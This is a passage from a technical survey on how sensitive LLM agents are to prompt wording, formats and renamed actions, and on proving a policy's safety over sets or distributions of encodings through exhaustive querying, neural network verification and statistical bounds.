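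Differences in internal representations don't necessarily lead to different actions. In TWC-Medium, models trained on all four formulations had similar success rates with each of them, although the similarity of their representations across formats stayed as low as before. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen2.5-72B in a labyrinth, which the prompt described either as a tree drawn in text characters or as a list of connections. With both descriptions, the model had similar vectors for states that call for the same action. The vectors also reflected the labyrinth's symmetries beyond what the depth of each state explains, but only with the drawing. The internal representation can therefore change with the format while keeping the information relevant to the choice, so determining whether the policy changed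 requires comparing the actions.

### Training against sensitivity

To make the vectors depend less on format, Aissi and colleagues added a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls some pairs of vectors together relative to others. In outline, the penalty for a pair of formats is

max(0, d(same state, two formats) − d(two states, one format) + 1),

where d is the squared distance between two vectors. It disappears once the same state in two formats is closer than two different states in one format, by a margin of 1. The agent still played only with the first formulation, but the penalty used all four.

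This raised the similarity across formats to between 0.81 and 0.94. The researchers then tested a fifth formulation that no model had seen in training, with new section names and a new order. The success rates in TWC-Medium were as follows.

| Model | Trained to play with all four formats | Trained with the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 0.80 | 0.86 |
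| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The remedy worked less well in BabyAI-Text, where GPT-Neo still did worse with prose and the smallest model struggled with both the game and the format changes.

Sadrieh tried a different approach, which addresses a conflict in ordinary training. When a model trains on several phrasings of one question, each phrasing produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its answer to that phrasing. The usual method averages these gradients. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two gradients contained changes in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total change.

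Gradient merging resolves such conflicts one parameter at a time. Sadrieh derived one of two new methods from the TIES procedure, which drops the smallest changes, finds the prevailing direction, and merges only the changes in that direction. The other method drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. When training could alter all of a model's parameters, the two methods nearly halved the variance per example with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on more phrasings raised accuracy the most but did not reliably reduce this variance.

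Sadrieh also tested an existing contrastive method and found that its gains didn't carry over to test data that differed from the training data. Aissi and colleagues had better results, perhaps because their fifth formulation came from the same game the models had trained on. Neither approach produces invariance. A model with half the variance still changes some answers, and we can't tell from a success rate of 0.92 whether the agent took the same actions as before.

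### Renamed actions

Renaming an action changes both the prompt, which lists the new name, and the parser, which accepts only that name. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments but left the tasks and the effects of the actions unchanged. They first used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and then meaningless symbols, each with a full description of what the action does.

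Models without special training for these environments mostly handled the new action names, but many models trained on recordings of successful runs did not. On the shopping site WebShop, AgentLM-14b's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the action names were replaced with synonyms, and to 3.1 when they were replaced with symbols. In one example, a trained agent kept writing "click" even though its instructions listed the valid actions as "find" and "press".

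Two models don't fit this division neatly. GPT-5-mini had no such training that the researchers know of, yet its WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols. A version of Qwen3-14b that the researchers trained on a different collection of recordings kept most of its WebShop score, with 88.9 before the change and 84.0 and 81.8 after it.

Gu and colleagues also offered the old and new names side by side and counted how often the agent used each. For K tasks, with n_old and n_new uses in each task, their measure of interface reliance is

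IR = exp( (1/K) · Σ log((n_old + 1)/(n_new + 1)) ).

A value of 1 means no preference, and a value of 10 means that the agent used the old name about ten times as often as the new one. AgentLM-70b had a value of 9.9 in a household game called ALFWorld but only 0.93 on WebShop. Yet replacing the old names with synonyms had cut its WebShop score from 50.2 to 2.3, and replacing them with symbols had cut it to 0. An agent can apparently use both names about equally often when both are available and still fail when the old one is removed, so a test of preferences can't replace a test of the new interface.

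The measurements help with choosing when to stop training. Early in Qwen3-8B's training on recorded runs, its score on a database task rose with the original names and fell with the new ones. Someone who watched only the score with the original names could have picked a version more sensitive to renaming than the model they started with.

### Rewording or new information

Some experiments change the information in the prompt as well as its wording. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger compared raw states with sentences on GPT-4o in October 2024, and their Frozen Lake comparison changes little besides the wording. The model did much better with the sentences. They add no information about the position, but the model does not have to convert "6" to "row 1, column 2".

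Their blackjack result is harder to interpret. The average reward reached 0.6 after 23 games with sentences and 0.3 after 50 games with raw cards. The sentences give the model the total of its cards but omit whether an ace can count as 11. The rewards are also noisy. In their later test, the standard deviation of a single game's reward was 0.94, so an average of five games, as in these results, has a standard error of about 0.42. A difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

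In a routing experiment by Goodyear and colleagues, information and wording together had a large effect on models' choices. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o repeatedly chose among three routes, one of which was never worse than the others for the individual driver. Game theory predicts that all 18 will take that route. The table gives the average number that did.

| What the prompt reports about past rounds | Full chat | Summary |
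|---|---|---|
| everyone's choices, own earnings | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| everyone's choices, own regret | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| own choices, own earnings | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| own choices, own regret | 17.52 | 17.71 |

The rows mostly differ in what information the agent receives. The two columns report the same facts about past rounds, but the full chat also includes the agent's own earlier replies, so comparing them doesn't isolate wording either. The first two rows of the summary column may come closest to a pure change in wording, because an agent that knows the cost formulas and how many drivers took each route can calculate its own regret. Reporting the regret mainly saves it that calculation, but the average still rose from 10.88 to 17.36.

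A model may also fail to use a fact that the prompt states plainly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares several ways of telling an agent which steps of a task are finished, blocked or cancelled, using the same rules and episodes for each. When the three tested models didn't reason before each turn, they used an accurate checklist unreliably. They did better with a list that they kept themselves, even though it wasn't checked for errors. Direct instructions at each turn helped only as far as the model obeyed them. A lossless rendering can be harder for a model to use than another text that has the same information, or even one that has mistakes.

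If the chosen rendering relation R admits both "State: 6" and the sentence about row 1, column 2, a proof has to cover the model's arithmetic errors as well as its sensitivity to style.

### Paraphrased tasks

In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) paraphrased 226 ALFWorld goal instructions, like "put a book in sidetable", in 29 ways each, for a total of 6,554 versions. Some reword the request ("could you put a book in the sidetable?"), some change the names of the objects ("put a novel in the end table"), and others do both.

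Every model's success rate fell, by 21% to 52% in relative terms. The model that did best on the original instructions had 7 billion parameters and was trained in ALFWorld with GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method. Its success rate fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. Qwen3-14B, a general model without this training, fell from 82.1% to 60.1%, so the trained model's lead shrank from 13.7 points to 1.7.

Synonyms for objects caused most of the drop in performance. In the game, the trained agents took a visible target over 90% of the time when the instruction used its original name, but only 20% to 56% of the time when it used a synonym. Given the complete list of object names, the 7-billion-parameter models matched nearly 80% of the synonyms to the right name, about as many as before training, so the drop was not caused by training having made them forget what the synonyms mean.

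Kim and colleagues think the difficulty arises because the agent can't see everything at once. An agent looking for a "novel" that finds a "book" can't be sure that no object called "novel" is in a closed drawer. They leave the model unchanged and add a separate program that compares the word in the instruction with the names seen so far, estimates the chance that a better match is still hidden, and eventually replaces the synonym with the object's name. This raised the GiGPO model's success rate on the paraphrased tasks from 61.8% to 77.4%.

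Some of the 29 types are less convincing as paraphrases than others. One turns the instruction into "is the book in the sidetable yet?", which many readers would answer with yes or no. Such questions, along with hints like "the sidetable is currently missing a book", caused the largest drops among the changes to the request. A designer could reasonably leave them out of R, but it would be harder to justify leaving out the replacement of "sidetable" with "end table".

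### Recent frontier agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, with five paraphrases of each. Sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely between models, and the newest ones improved modestly. Changes to the tools' formats, such as renamed parameters or reordered fields, had little effect on most models.

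Their measure of robustness to paraphrase is

R_prompt = min(accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with original wording, 1).

An agent can score 1 even if a paraphrase completely changes which tasks it solves. If it solved 13 of the 26 customer service tasks with the original wording and only the other 13 with a paraphrase, both accuracies would be 50% and the score would be 1. The nearly perfect scores for tool formats have the same limitation because they use the same kind of ratio. The results are also noisy. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents often solved a task in one run and failed it in another.

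*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models with larger changes to the user's request, the procedures to follow, the context from earlier work or the descriptions of tools. Each change removed information, added irrelevant information or made some of the information false. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their score on a set of professional tasks and 26.4% on a set of tasks with software tools. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6, Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.0 to 47.0. Each set had only 25 original tasks, so small differences between models are unreliable.

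A correct agent should sometimes act differently after these changes, because they are not paraphrases. If a request no longer contains a necessary figure, for example, the agent should ask for it. Irrelevant additions are the closest to a change in wording, because a program like D could ignore them and recover the same state. Xu and colleagues compared all the types of change on five models. Irrelevant additions did the most harm on the professional tasks, but missing information did more harm than irrelevant additions on the software tasks.

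### Whether scoring rules create the sensitivity

Part of the measured sensitivity may come from the evaluation rather than the model, a question that *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) addresses. When a new prompt leads a model to give the same answer in a different form, a strict scoring rule can mark it wrong. Changing the rule alone can move a score by several points, as Hu and colleagues found with their two parsers. Strict scoring may also explain some of GPT-4o's drop to 33% when the separator was a question mark.

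Several of the results above are hard to explain this way. The agents of Aissi and colleagues chose from a list of valid actions, and the game determined whether they succeeded, so there was no free-form answer to misread. GPT-5.4 gave a clear "yes" to nearly every contract clause, and only about half of those answers were right, so the form of its answers doesn't explain its errors either. The agents in ALFWorld also erred in their actions, leaving visible objects where they were.

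The scoring objection applies only partly to the renamed actions. A more lenient parser could treat "click" as "press", and the agent would succeed more often without any change to the model. But if the deployed parser rejects "click", the agent still fails to buy the product. Since the parser is part of the policy, the objection mainly helps decide whether to repair the parser or the model.

A second language model that judges answers by their meaning would avoid the problem with strict matching, but its judgments can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same texts to judge under five versions of the instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.89 across repeated runs with the same instructions.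 Across different versions, the paper reports an overall kappa of 0.24, although the averages in its breakdown by task come to about 0.40. Kappa was 0.80 for people who rated answers under the same variations.

Judges did better when the criteria were concrete. The average kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer stayed faithful to the evidence and 0.28 for open-ended quality. A fixed judge may therefore be a fair way to score factual answers, but wording can still affect the results after switching to one.

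### Disagreement in every reachable state

None of these studies compares a model's actions under two wordings in every state the agent can reach. Accuracy is an average over questions, and a success rate is an average over whole runs.

A large fall in success implies that disagreements are frequent. The GiGPO model lost 34 points, so by the disagreement bound from the previous section, and ignoring chance variation, at least 34% of its original runs pass through a state where the new wording changes the action, on average over the paraphrases. A steady success rate does not imply that disagreements are rare. In an example from Aissi and colleagues, an agent trained on the separate-lines format was given the tagged format and went back and forth between two actions four times before completing the task. The run counts as a success, but a taxi low on fuel could have run out during the same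 detour.

The figures on how often agents take a visible target are the closest to what is needed for a proof, because they measure single decisions. But they combine decisions from many states and include only states where the target is visible.

The missing experiment would be easy for a small task. Testing 29 wordings on the frozen lake would take 11 × 29 = 319 prompts, with sampling and parsing held fixed. Testing them on Llama 3.2's chain of 691 states in Stock Market would take about 20,000. The experiment would produce a disagreement set for each wording. If all the sets were empty, the certificate for the original template would extend to those 29 wordings, but not to untested ones.

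## Proving a property for every encoding in a defined set

Those 29 wordings form a finite list. To cover wordings that nobody has written down, a designer needs a rule that generates them and a program that decides whether a given text follows the rule. The rule determines what the proof leaves out and how long the proof takes.

### Lists, grammars, orders and synonyms

The simplest set is a finite list of templates. A program checks whether a text belongs to the set by comparing it with each template and reading the values out of the slots. The set excludes any text that doesn't match a template exactly, even if the only difference is an extra space.

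A grammar describes many templates at once. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote one for FormatSpread, the method for measuring how formatting affects accuracy. Its basic unit is a field, which has the form

f(d) s ⟨text⟩.

Here d is a descriptor such as "Passage", s is a separator such as a colon and a space, f changes only the descriptor's capitalization, and ⟨text⟩ is a slot for a value. Other rules join several fields with a chosen spacing, or number them in styles such as "(A)" or "[1]". The user supplies a finite set of options for each choice. Such a grammar could turn "capital=20;stocks=3" in the Stock Market prompt into "CAPITAL: 20 || STOCKS: 3".

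Two formats are equivalent in this grammar if they apply the same rules to the same descriptors in the same order, even if their separators, spacing, capitals and numbering styles differ. A designer can therefore define the set as one format and all its equivalents. The set is finite, so a program can check whether a format belongs to it by generating every member and comparing the format with each. The set excludes reordered fields and synonyms. Sclar and colleagues deliberately kept the descriptors' wording fixed so that the meaning would stay the same.

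The grammar also has restrictions that keep the formats natural. If two separators are the same in the original format, they must change together. With ten possible separators, a line of five fields has ten versions instead of 100,000. When list labels change from A and B to I and II, any instruction that mentions them changes too.

A separator that is harmless in one prompt can mislead in another. Some of FormatSpread's formats put a dash between the descriptor and the value, as in "SENTENCE - ". In a frozen lake prompt that explains LEFT as "pos - 1", such a format would write cell 6 as "pos - 6". A program like D could still recover cell 6, but a reader might mistake this for a subtraction.

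Reordering needs a separate rule. If every field includes its name, a program can check whether one text is a reordering of another by splitting both into fields, sorting them and comparing the results. A line of n fields has n! orders. Without names, reordering changes the state, since "1, 2" and "2, 1" are different cells. The set of all orders includes no other changes unless the designer combines it with a grammar.

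A synonym closure contains every text produced by replacing words in one original text, using a list of permitted replacements for each word. A program can check whether a text is in the closure by comparing it with the original word by word. If ten words have four options each (the original and three synonyms), the closure contains 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 texts. It excludes changes to sentence structure, so the closure of "pos=6" doesn't contain "row 1, column 2".

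The designer must also specify whether one replacement can be applied to the result of another. If the list allows replacing "book" with "novel" and "novel" with "new", two steps turn "book" into "new". Even a single replacement can change the meaning. Casadio and colleagues cite a case where changing "good" to "best" affects whether one sentence follows from another.

### Sending every text to the model

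The modified tool described earlier gives a proof for any finite set of renderings. In every state the agent can reach under some mixture of renderings, a program sends all the admitted texts to the model and collects the model's actions in G(s). Storm then computes the maximum risk.

In Stock Market, the state line of Gross and colleagues' prompt has five named fields (buying price, selling price, capital, stocks and last action price), which can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways. Llama 3.2's chain has 691 states, so covering every order takes 691 × 120 = 82,920 queries. Building and checking the original chain took 678 seconds. At the same rate, all 120 orders would take about 22.6 hours.

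The check could take longer than estimated, because a new order may lead the model to an action it never chose before. That action may lead to new states, each of which needs another 120 queries. Some models are much faster, though. Mistral's chain has only 48 states and took 8 seconds, so 120 orders would take 16 minutes if no new states appeared.

The prompt names the five fields again in the instructions. If the two orders can vary independently, each state has 120² = 14,400 prompts. Formatting choices multiply in the same way, so six independent choices with five options each give 5⁶ = 15,625 formats. The table shows the time for Llama 3.2, assuming that no new states appear.

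| Admitted renderings | Prompts per state | Time for 691 states |
|---|---|---|
| the original template | 1 | 11 minutes |
| all orders of the state line | 120 | 22.6 hours |
| all orders in the instructions and the state line | 14,400 | 113 days |
| six format choices with five options each | 15,625 | 123 days |
| the same formats in all orders of the state line | 1,875,000 | 40 years |

Gross and colleagues ran their experiments on a single machine with a laptop processor. The queries are independent, so a thousand such machines could finish the last row in about two weeks if they all reproduce the outputs of the deployed system. Small tasks are feasible even on one machine. On the frozen lake, 15,625 formats for each of 11 cells make 171,875 prompts, which would take about six hours at Mistral's speed of eight prompts per second.

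The program can skip some queries without weakening the proof. Once G(s) contains every action available in a state, the remaining renderings of that state can't add to it. In Stock Market, the program could stop querying a state once the model had answered BUY, SELL and HOLD. This helps least with a model that is insensitive to wording, because the program has to try every rendering to confirm that the answer never changes.

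The program can also skip a state if every action there is acceptable. For example, if the model follows the best policy in every other cell of the lake, no action in cell 6 can raise the risk above 0.3, so the program needs no queries there when the requirement is a risk of at most 0.3. If the requirement is stricter, the program can periodically check the partly built MDP and stop at the first violation.

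A verifier can also avoid repeating computation when texts begin the same way. Casadio and colleagues describe ARC, a verifier that stores a network's internal state after a shared beginning and reuses it for every continuation. A server can do something similar with prompts that differ only in their last lines. Because this reuse can change a language model's output, the deployed system would have to reuse computation in the same way for the guarantee to apply.

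Sclar and colleagues call a full exploration of prompt formats intractable because the computation required grows in proportion to the number of formats. FormatSpread instead samples some formats and searches them for the best and worst. This search can reveal a violation of a property, but it cannot rule out violations in formats it did not test.

### Enclosing the texts in a region

A network first converts text into vectors. Some verifiers can prove that a network gives the same answer at all of the infinitely many points in a region of vectors. If the region contains the vectors of all renderings of a state, a single proof covers every rendering.

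This works well for synonyms. In the sentence with ten replaceable words and four options for each, a program draws the smallest box around the four word vectors at each position. This takes only 40 vectors, but the ten boxes together contain all 1,048,576 combinations. Each synonym has to take up as many tokens as the word it replaces, or the later positions no longer line up. According to Casadio and colleagues' review, Jia and others used this idea in 2019 to certify small text classifiers against word substitution.

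The verifier then passes the boxes through the network layer by layer, using the interval arithmetic described earlier. The intervals are sound, but they widen at every layer. Casadio and colleagues report that in networks with more than about ten layers, plain intervals are usually too wide to prove anything useful.

Paraphrases of a whole sentence don't keep each word in its place, so the boxes can't be built position by position. Casadio and colleagues work with one vector per sentence instead. They studied two classifiers that could guard a chatbot. One recognizes questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognizes medical questions. Their method has four steps:

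1. **Perturb.** A program rewrites each training sentence in several ways. It adds typing errors, deletes or repeats words, or has a language model rephrase the sentence.
2. **Embed.** A fixed model converts the original and its rewrites into vectors. In the main experiments this model has 22 million parameters, and the classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence.
3. **Enclose.** The program draws a region around these vectors.
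4. **Verify.** A verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the region.

The tightest convex region around a set of vectors is their convex hull, but the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A hyper-rectangle, a box in many dimensions, needs only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, but it can contain a lot of empty space. In two dimensions, the smallest upright box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the line segment between the two points. Casadio and colleagues similarly rotate the axes to align with the directions in which the vectors vary most.

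Verifiability is the percentage of regions for which the proof succeeds. Generalisability is the percentage of a large collection of rewritten sentences whose vectors lie in at least one region. The table gives both for a classifier without special training, using a verifier called ERAN. The small cubes extend 0.005 from each sentence's vector along every axis, and the large cubes extend 0.05.

| Regions | Robot questions: contained | Robot questions: verified | Medical questions: contained | Medical questions: verified |
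|---|---|---|---|---|
| small cube around each sentence | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| large cube around each sentence | 38.47% | 0% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| one box around the whole class | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% | 0% |
| rotated box around each sentence's rewrites | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no new sentences. The boxes around rewrites do better than the large cubes on both measures, although the two have similar volumes for the robot questions. So a region's shape matters as well as its size.

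The results in the last row improve a great deal with a better verifier, Marabou, which verified 11.69% of these boxes for robot questions and 61.57% for medical ones. Marabou is complete, so it can in principle always either prove the property or find a counterexample. Casadio and colleagues then trained the classifiers on the most difficult points inside the boxes, which raised the figures to 45.12% and 82.24%.

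Together, these percentages make the results look better than they are, because generalisability in the table counts sentences in all regions, including those where the proof failed. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the verified regions, which contained 21.65% of the rewritten robot questions and 70.6% of the rewritten medical questions with their best classifier. The same kinds of rewriting also produced both the test sentences and the regions, so the regions could cover much less of what real users write.

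### The embedding gap

A region of vectors meant to represent a set of sentences can leave out the encodings of some of those sentences, and it can include vectors that don't encode any sentence in the set.

A box drawn around the embeddings of 16 rewrites may not contain the embedding of another rewrite, so a correct proof about the box doesn't guarantee the property for every paraphrase. A designer could embed every admitted text and draw a box around all the vectors, but running the small classifier on each vector would then be easier than verifying the box. The box is useful only if it also covers texts outside the list, or if a program can compute it from a few vectors, as with synonyms.

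Nearly all the points in a box correspond to no sentence. If the classifier is wrong at one of them, the proof fails, even though no user could cause the error. The box can also contain a real sentence with a different meaning, which Casadio and colleagues call an embedding error. For robot questions, at most 3 of 3,400 boxes contained such a sentence from the ones they tested. One was "You a chump", a rewrite of "Are you a chump?" They found no embedding errors for medical questions.

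Bad paraphrases make this worse by enlarging the box of encodings before verification starts. One medical rewrite, for example, turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" Two people checked a sample of the rewrites. One judged that 20% of the language model's versions of robot questions no longer belonged to the original class, and the other put the figure at 24%.

The gap is probably wider for descriptions of states, where changing one character can turn safe ice into a hole. In Aissi and colleagues' agents, the internal vectors clustered by format much more than by state. A region that contains several formats of cell 6, with some margin, is therefore likely to contain prompts for other cells too. If those cells need different actions, a good policy can't choose the same action throughout the region, so the proof must fail.

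Casadio and colleagues' verifier also analyses only the classifier, which has a few thousand parameters, and treats the much larger embedding model as a fixed function. They suggest putting such a classifier in front of a language model as a filter that can send medical questions to a system with fixed rules. The proof would then cover the filter's decision for vectors in the verified regions, but not what the language model writes. To verify a policy O(f(I(s))) in this way, the verifier would have to propagate the region through f itself.

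### Verifying whole transformers

Language models are transformers, networks in which attention determines how strongly each token affects the others. According to Casadio and colleagues' review, deterministic methods had verified transformers with about a million parameters by 2021, and αβ-CROWN, a leading general verifier, can handle networks with up to tens of millions.

By September 2026, the most advanced verification work had reached GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied their method to versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They knew of no earlier end-to-end verification at the 124-million scale. Much of the work concerns the model's internals, such as whether one part always gives the most attention to the same token.

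Part of the improvement comes from using facts that plain intervals ignore, such as that attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has bounded three weights by the intervals [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. From these intervals alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first is larger. But the three lower ends add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is larger than the second by 0.2. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also aim to verify transformers more precisely.

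On the larger GPT-2 model, Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of cases, at about 45 minutes each. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the property may hold in many of the cases they could not certify. In the first layer, the bounds follow from formulas. The guarantee is weaker for deeper layers and whole models, because Zhang and colleagues estimate one source of error from samples and multiply it by 1.5 or 2 for safety instead of proving a bound on it. They found no counterexamples in 450 tests.

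The size of the regions is a bigger obstacle to guarantees about wording. Usually, they extend only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token's vector. Such a region contains only the original text, so the proof does not cover paraphrases.

Zhang and colleagues also built regions from sets of five paraphrases for BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. Two parts of its first layer had seemed completely stable in the small regions. Across the paraphrases, the first part kept its main target of attention in 43% to 57% of cases, and the second did so in 0% to 57%. This result is closer to the question about encodings, but it concerns attention in one layer, not the model's answer.

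Llama 3.2, one of the smaller models in Gross and colleagues' experiments, has about 24 times as many parameters as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It may also generate several tokens before the parser finds an action, and each token requires another pass through the network. For agents that use models like this, sending every text to the model remains the practical way to get a proof. The time this takes depends on the number of texts and the speed of the model rather than on what a verifier can analyse.

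### Images of the same state

Controllers that steer by camera have a similar problem. An aircraft's camera can record many different images from the same position on a runway, depending on the light and the markings on the ground. Urban and Miné mention image-based taxiing among the tasks that make machine learning attractive to the aviation industry.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a controller for this task. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce runway images from the aircraft's state and a few extra numbers that represent the other variation in the images. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so existing verifiers can bound the steering commands for all generated images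 of a state at once. Using a model of how the aircraft moves, Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

The range of steering commands for a state corresponds to G(s), and the generator corresponds to the rendering relation. The proof therefore assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera might deliver. Katz and colleagues use a measure of recall to estimate how well the generator covers plausible images, much as Casadio and colleagues use generalisability. An estimate from sample images can reveal a gap in the generator's coverage, but it can't rule one out. If the generator never draws an oil stain, for example, the proof doesn't cover images that contain one.

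A language model that paraphrases descriptions could serve as a generator for text, with its random seed replacing the extra numbers. But it outputs discrete tokens, so the combined system is not one continuous function, and the verifier would have to analyse two large models instead of one. A grammar avoids both problems, and a program can determine exactly which texts the grammar produces. However, the grammar doesn't cover a user who describes cell 6 in words it lacks.

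## Guarantees over a probability distribution of encodings

Sending the Stock Market prompt to Llama 3.2 in every format and with every order of the state line would take about 40 years. A statistical certificate needs only a few hundred randomly chosen encodings, but a small share of the encodings may still fail, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

The engineer chooses a probability distribution over encodings, for example one that makes all formats in a grammar equally likely. A program draws n independent samples from it, tests each one and counts the failures. Let q be the probability that a new sample fails. Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to compute an upper bound on q from the count. The bound is the largest q for which the probability of getting that many failures or fewer is at least 5%.

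The calculation is short when no sample fails. The probability of n clean samples is (1 − q)^n, and 0.95^59 is about 0.048. If q were 5% or more, 59 clean samples would therefore occur less than 5% of the time, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that q is below 5%. In general the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. It takes about 300 clean samples to get below 1%, and 2,995 to get below 0.1%. If one sample fails, the 1% bound takes 473 samples. (These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided interval, which also limits q from below, takes 72 clean samples for 5% and 368 for 1%.)

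The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true q is, the procedure gives a bound below q at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that q has a 95% probability of being below the bound computed for this particular model.

Normally the engineer also has to fix the sample size n in advance, because someone who keeps sampling until the bound looks good may just be waiting for a lucky streak. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) proves an exception when every trial succeeds. The bound then holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the engineer can stop as soon as the bound is low enough, but a single failure removes this guarantee.

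These numbers don't depend on how many encodings exist. A sample of 300 is as informative about a billion encodings as about a thousand, and the set of encodings can be infinite.

### What counts as one sample

The engineer can sample whole encoders, single prompts or complete runs, and each choice supports a different guarantee. The table assumes a risk limit of 0.2 and 300 samples without a failure.

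| One sample | It fails if | What the certificate states, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| an encoder, whose whole chain Storm then checks | the computed risk is above 0.2 | If one encoder is drawn and used throughout, its risk exceeds 0.2 with probability below 1%. |
| a state and a rendering of it | the action differs from the one under the verified template | The action changes for fewer than 1% of the pairs drawn this way. |
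| a complete run with a new rendering at every step | the agent falls into a hole | Fewer than 1% of such runs end in a hole. |

Sampling encoders preserves the most from model checking, because Storm still computes the risk for each encoder exactly and only the choice of encoder is random. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) use this method for MDPs whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters. They sample parameter values, check each resulting MDP separately, and bound the probability that a new one satisfies the property. The number of samples they need doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) notes that their method works even if the distribution is unknown, as long as it can be sampled. An engineer could therefore sample templates from a log of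 real prompts without knowing how common each one is.

300 encoders take two and a half minutes at Mistral's speed on the frozen lake, and about 56 hours for Llama 3.2 in Stock Market if the other templates lead to chains of a similar size. The result doesn't cover an agent whose template changes during an episode, because switching between two safe encoders can be unsafe.

Testing a random pair of a state and an encoder takes only one prompt, far fewer than testing an encoder on every state, but a high success rate over pairs doesn't imply that a high proportion of encoders are safe. Suppose every encoder in Stock Market leads the model to a fatal answer in exactly one of the 691 states. Then no encoder is safe, although only one pair in 691 fails. A test of 300 random pairs would find no failure about 65% of the time, and it would be correct to report that fewer than 1% of pairs fail.

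If a share q of the encoder-state pairs fails, the share of encoders that fail in at least one of the 691 states can be as high as 691q. To bring this bound below 1%, the engineer needs to check about 207,000 pairs and find no failures. Checking 300 encoders in all 691 states takes almost the same number of prompts, so sampling pairs doesn't reduce the number of prompts if the goal is a statement about encoders.

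Testing on complete runs accounts for switching between wordings, and even for a writer who reacts to earlier moves, provided that the test includes such a writer. The results also reflect random slips on the ice. The policy that maximizes the chance of reaching the frisbee falls into a hole with probability 3/17, so a test of 300 runs would typically count about 53 falls. The upper bound on the probability of a fall would then be about 0.22, and the policy would fail to meet a limit of 0.2 even though 3/17 is below that limit. More runs would bring the bound closer to 3/17, which Storm computes without any simulation. *AgentAssay* (2026) also uses complete runs as samples, in tests of agents whose behaviour varies between repetitions. In these tests, an agent whose true success rate is below the required level passes with probability at most α, which the tester chooses.

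### Specifying the distribution with Lumos

To draw independent samples, the engineer has to write the distribution down as a program. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for this purpose. A Lumos program starts from a graph in which each node holds one or more short texts, and edges join related nodes. For the frozen lake, one node could represent cell 6 and hold both "pos=6" and "row 1, column 2, counting from zero". The program then does the following:

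1. It draws nodes one after another, with probabilities that the programmer sets. A later draw can depend on an earlier one, for example by allowing only neighbours of the last node.
2. It puts the texts of these nodes into the slots of a template. If a node has several texts, it picks one at random.
3. If the programmer wants, it sends the result to an outside tool that paraphrases it or turns it into an image.
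4. It sends the prompt to the model, and a judge function marks the reply as acceptable or not.

Lumos repeats these steps n times and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval from the marks. For the samples to be independent and come from one distribution, each repetition has to start fresh, and the external tools can't keep any memory between repetitions or change during the test. A paraphrasing program that avoids repeating its earlier sentences would violate these conditions, as would a hosted model that its provider updates during the test.

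Lumos checks that a paraphrasing tool returns a text, but not that the text has the right meaning. For state descriptions, the program D from earlier can check the meaning and discard every text from which it doesn't recover the intended state. The certificate then applies to the distribution of the remaining texts.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two older models that answer questions about images from a driving simulator. Each interval in the table is based on 200 samples and bounds the probability of a correct answer with 95% confidence.

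| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava-1.5-7B | 0.89 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava-1.5-7B | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
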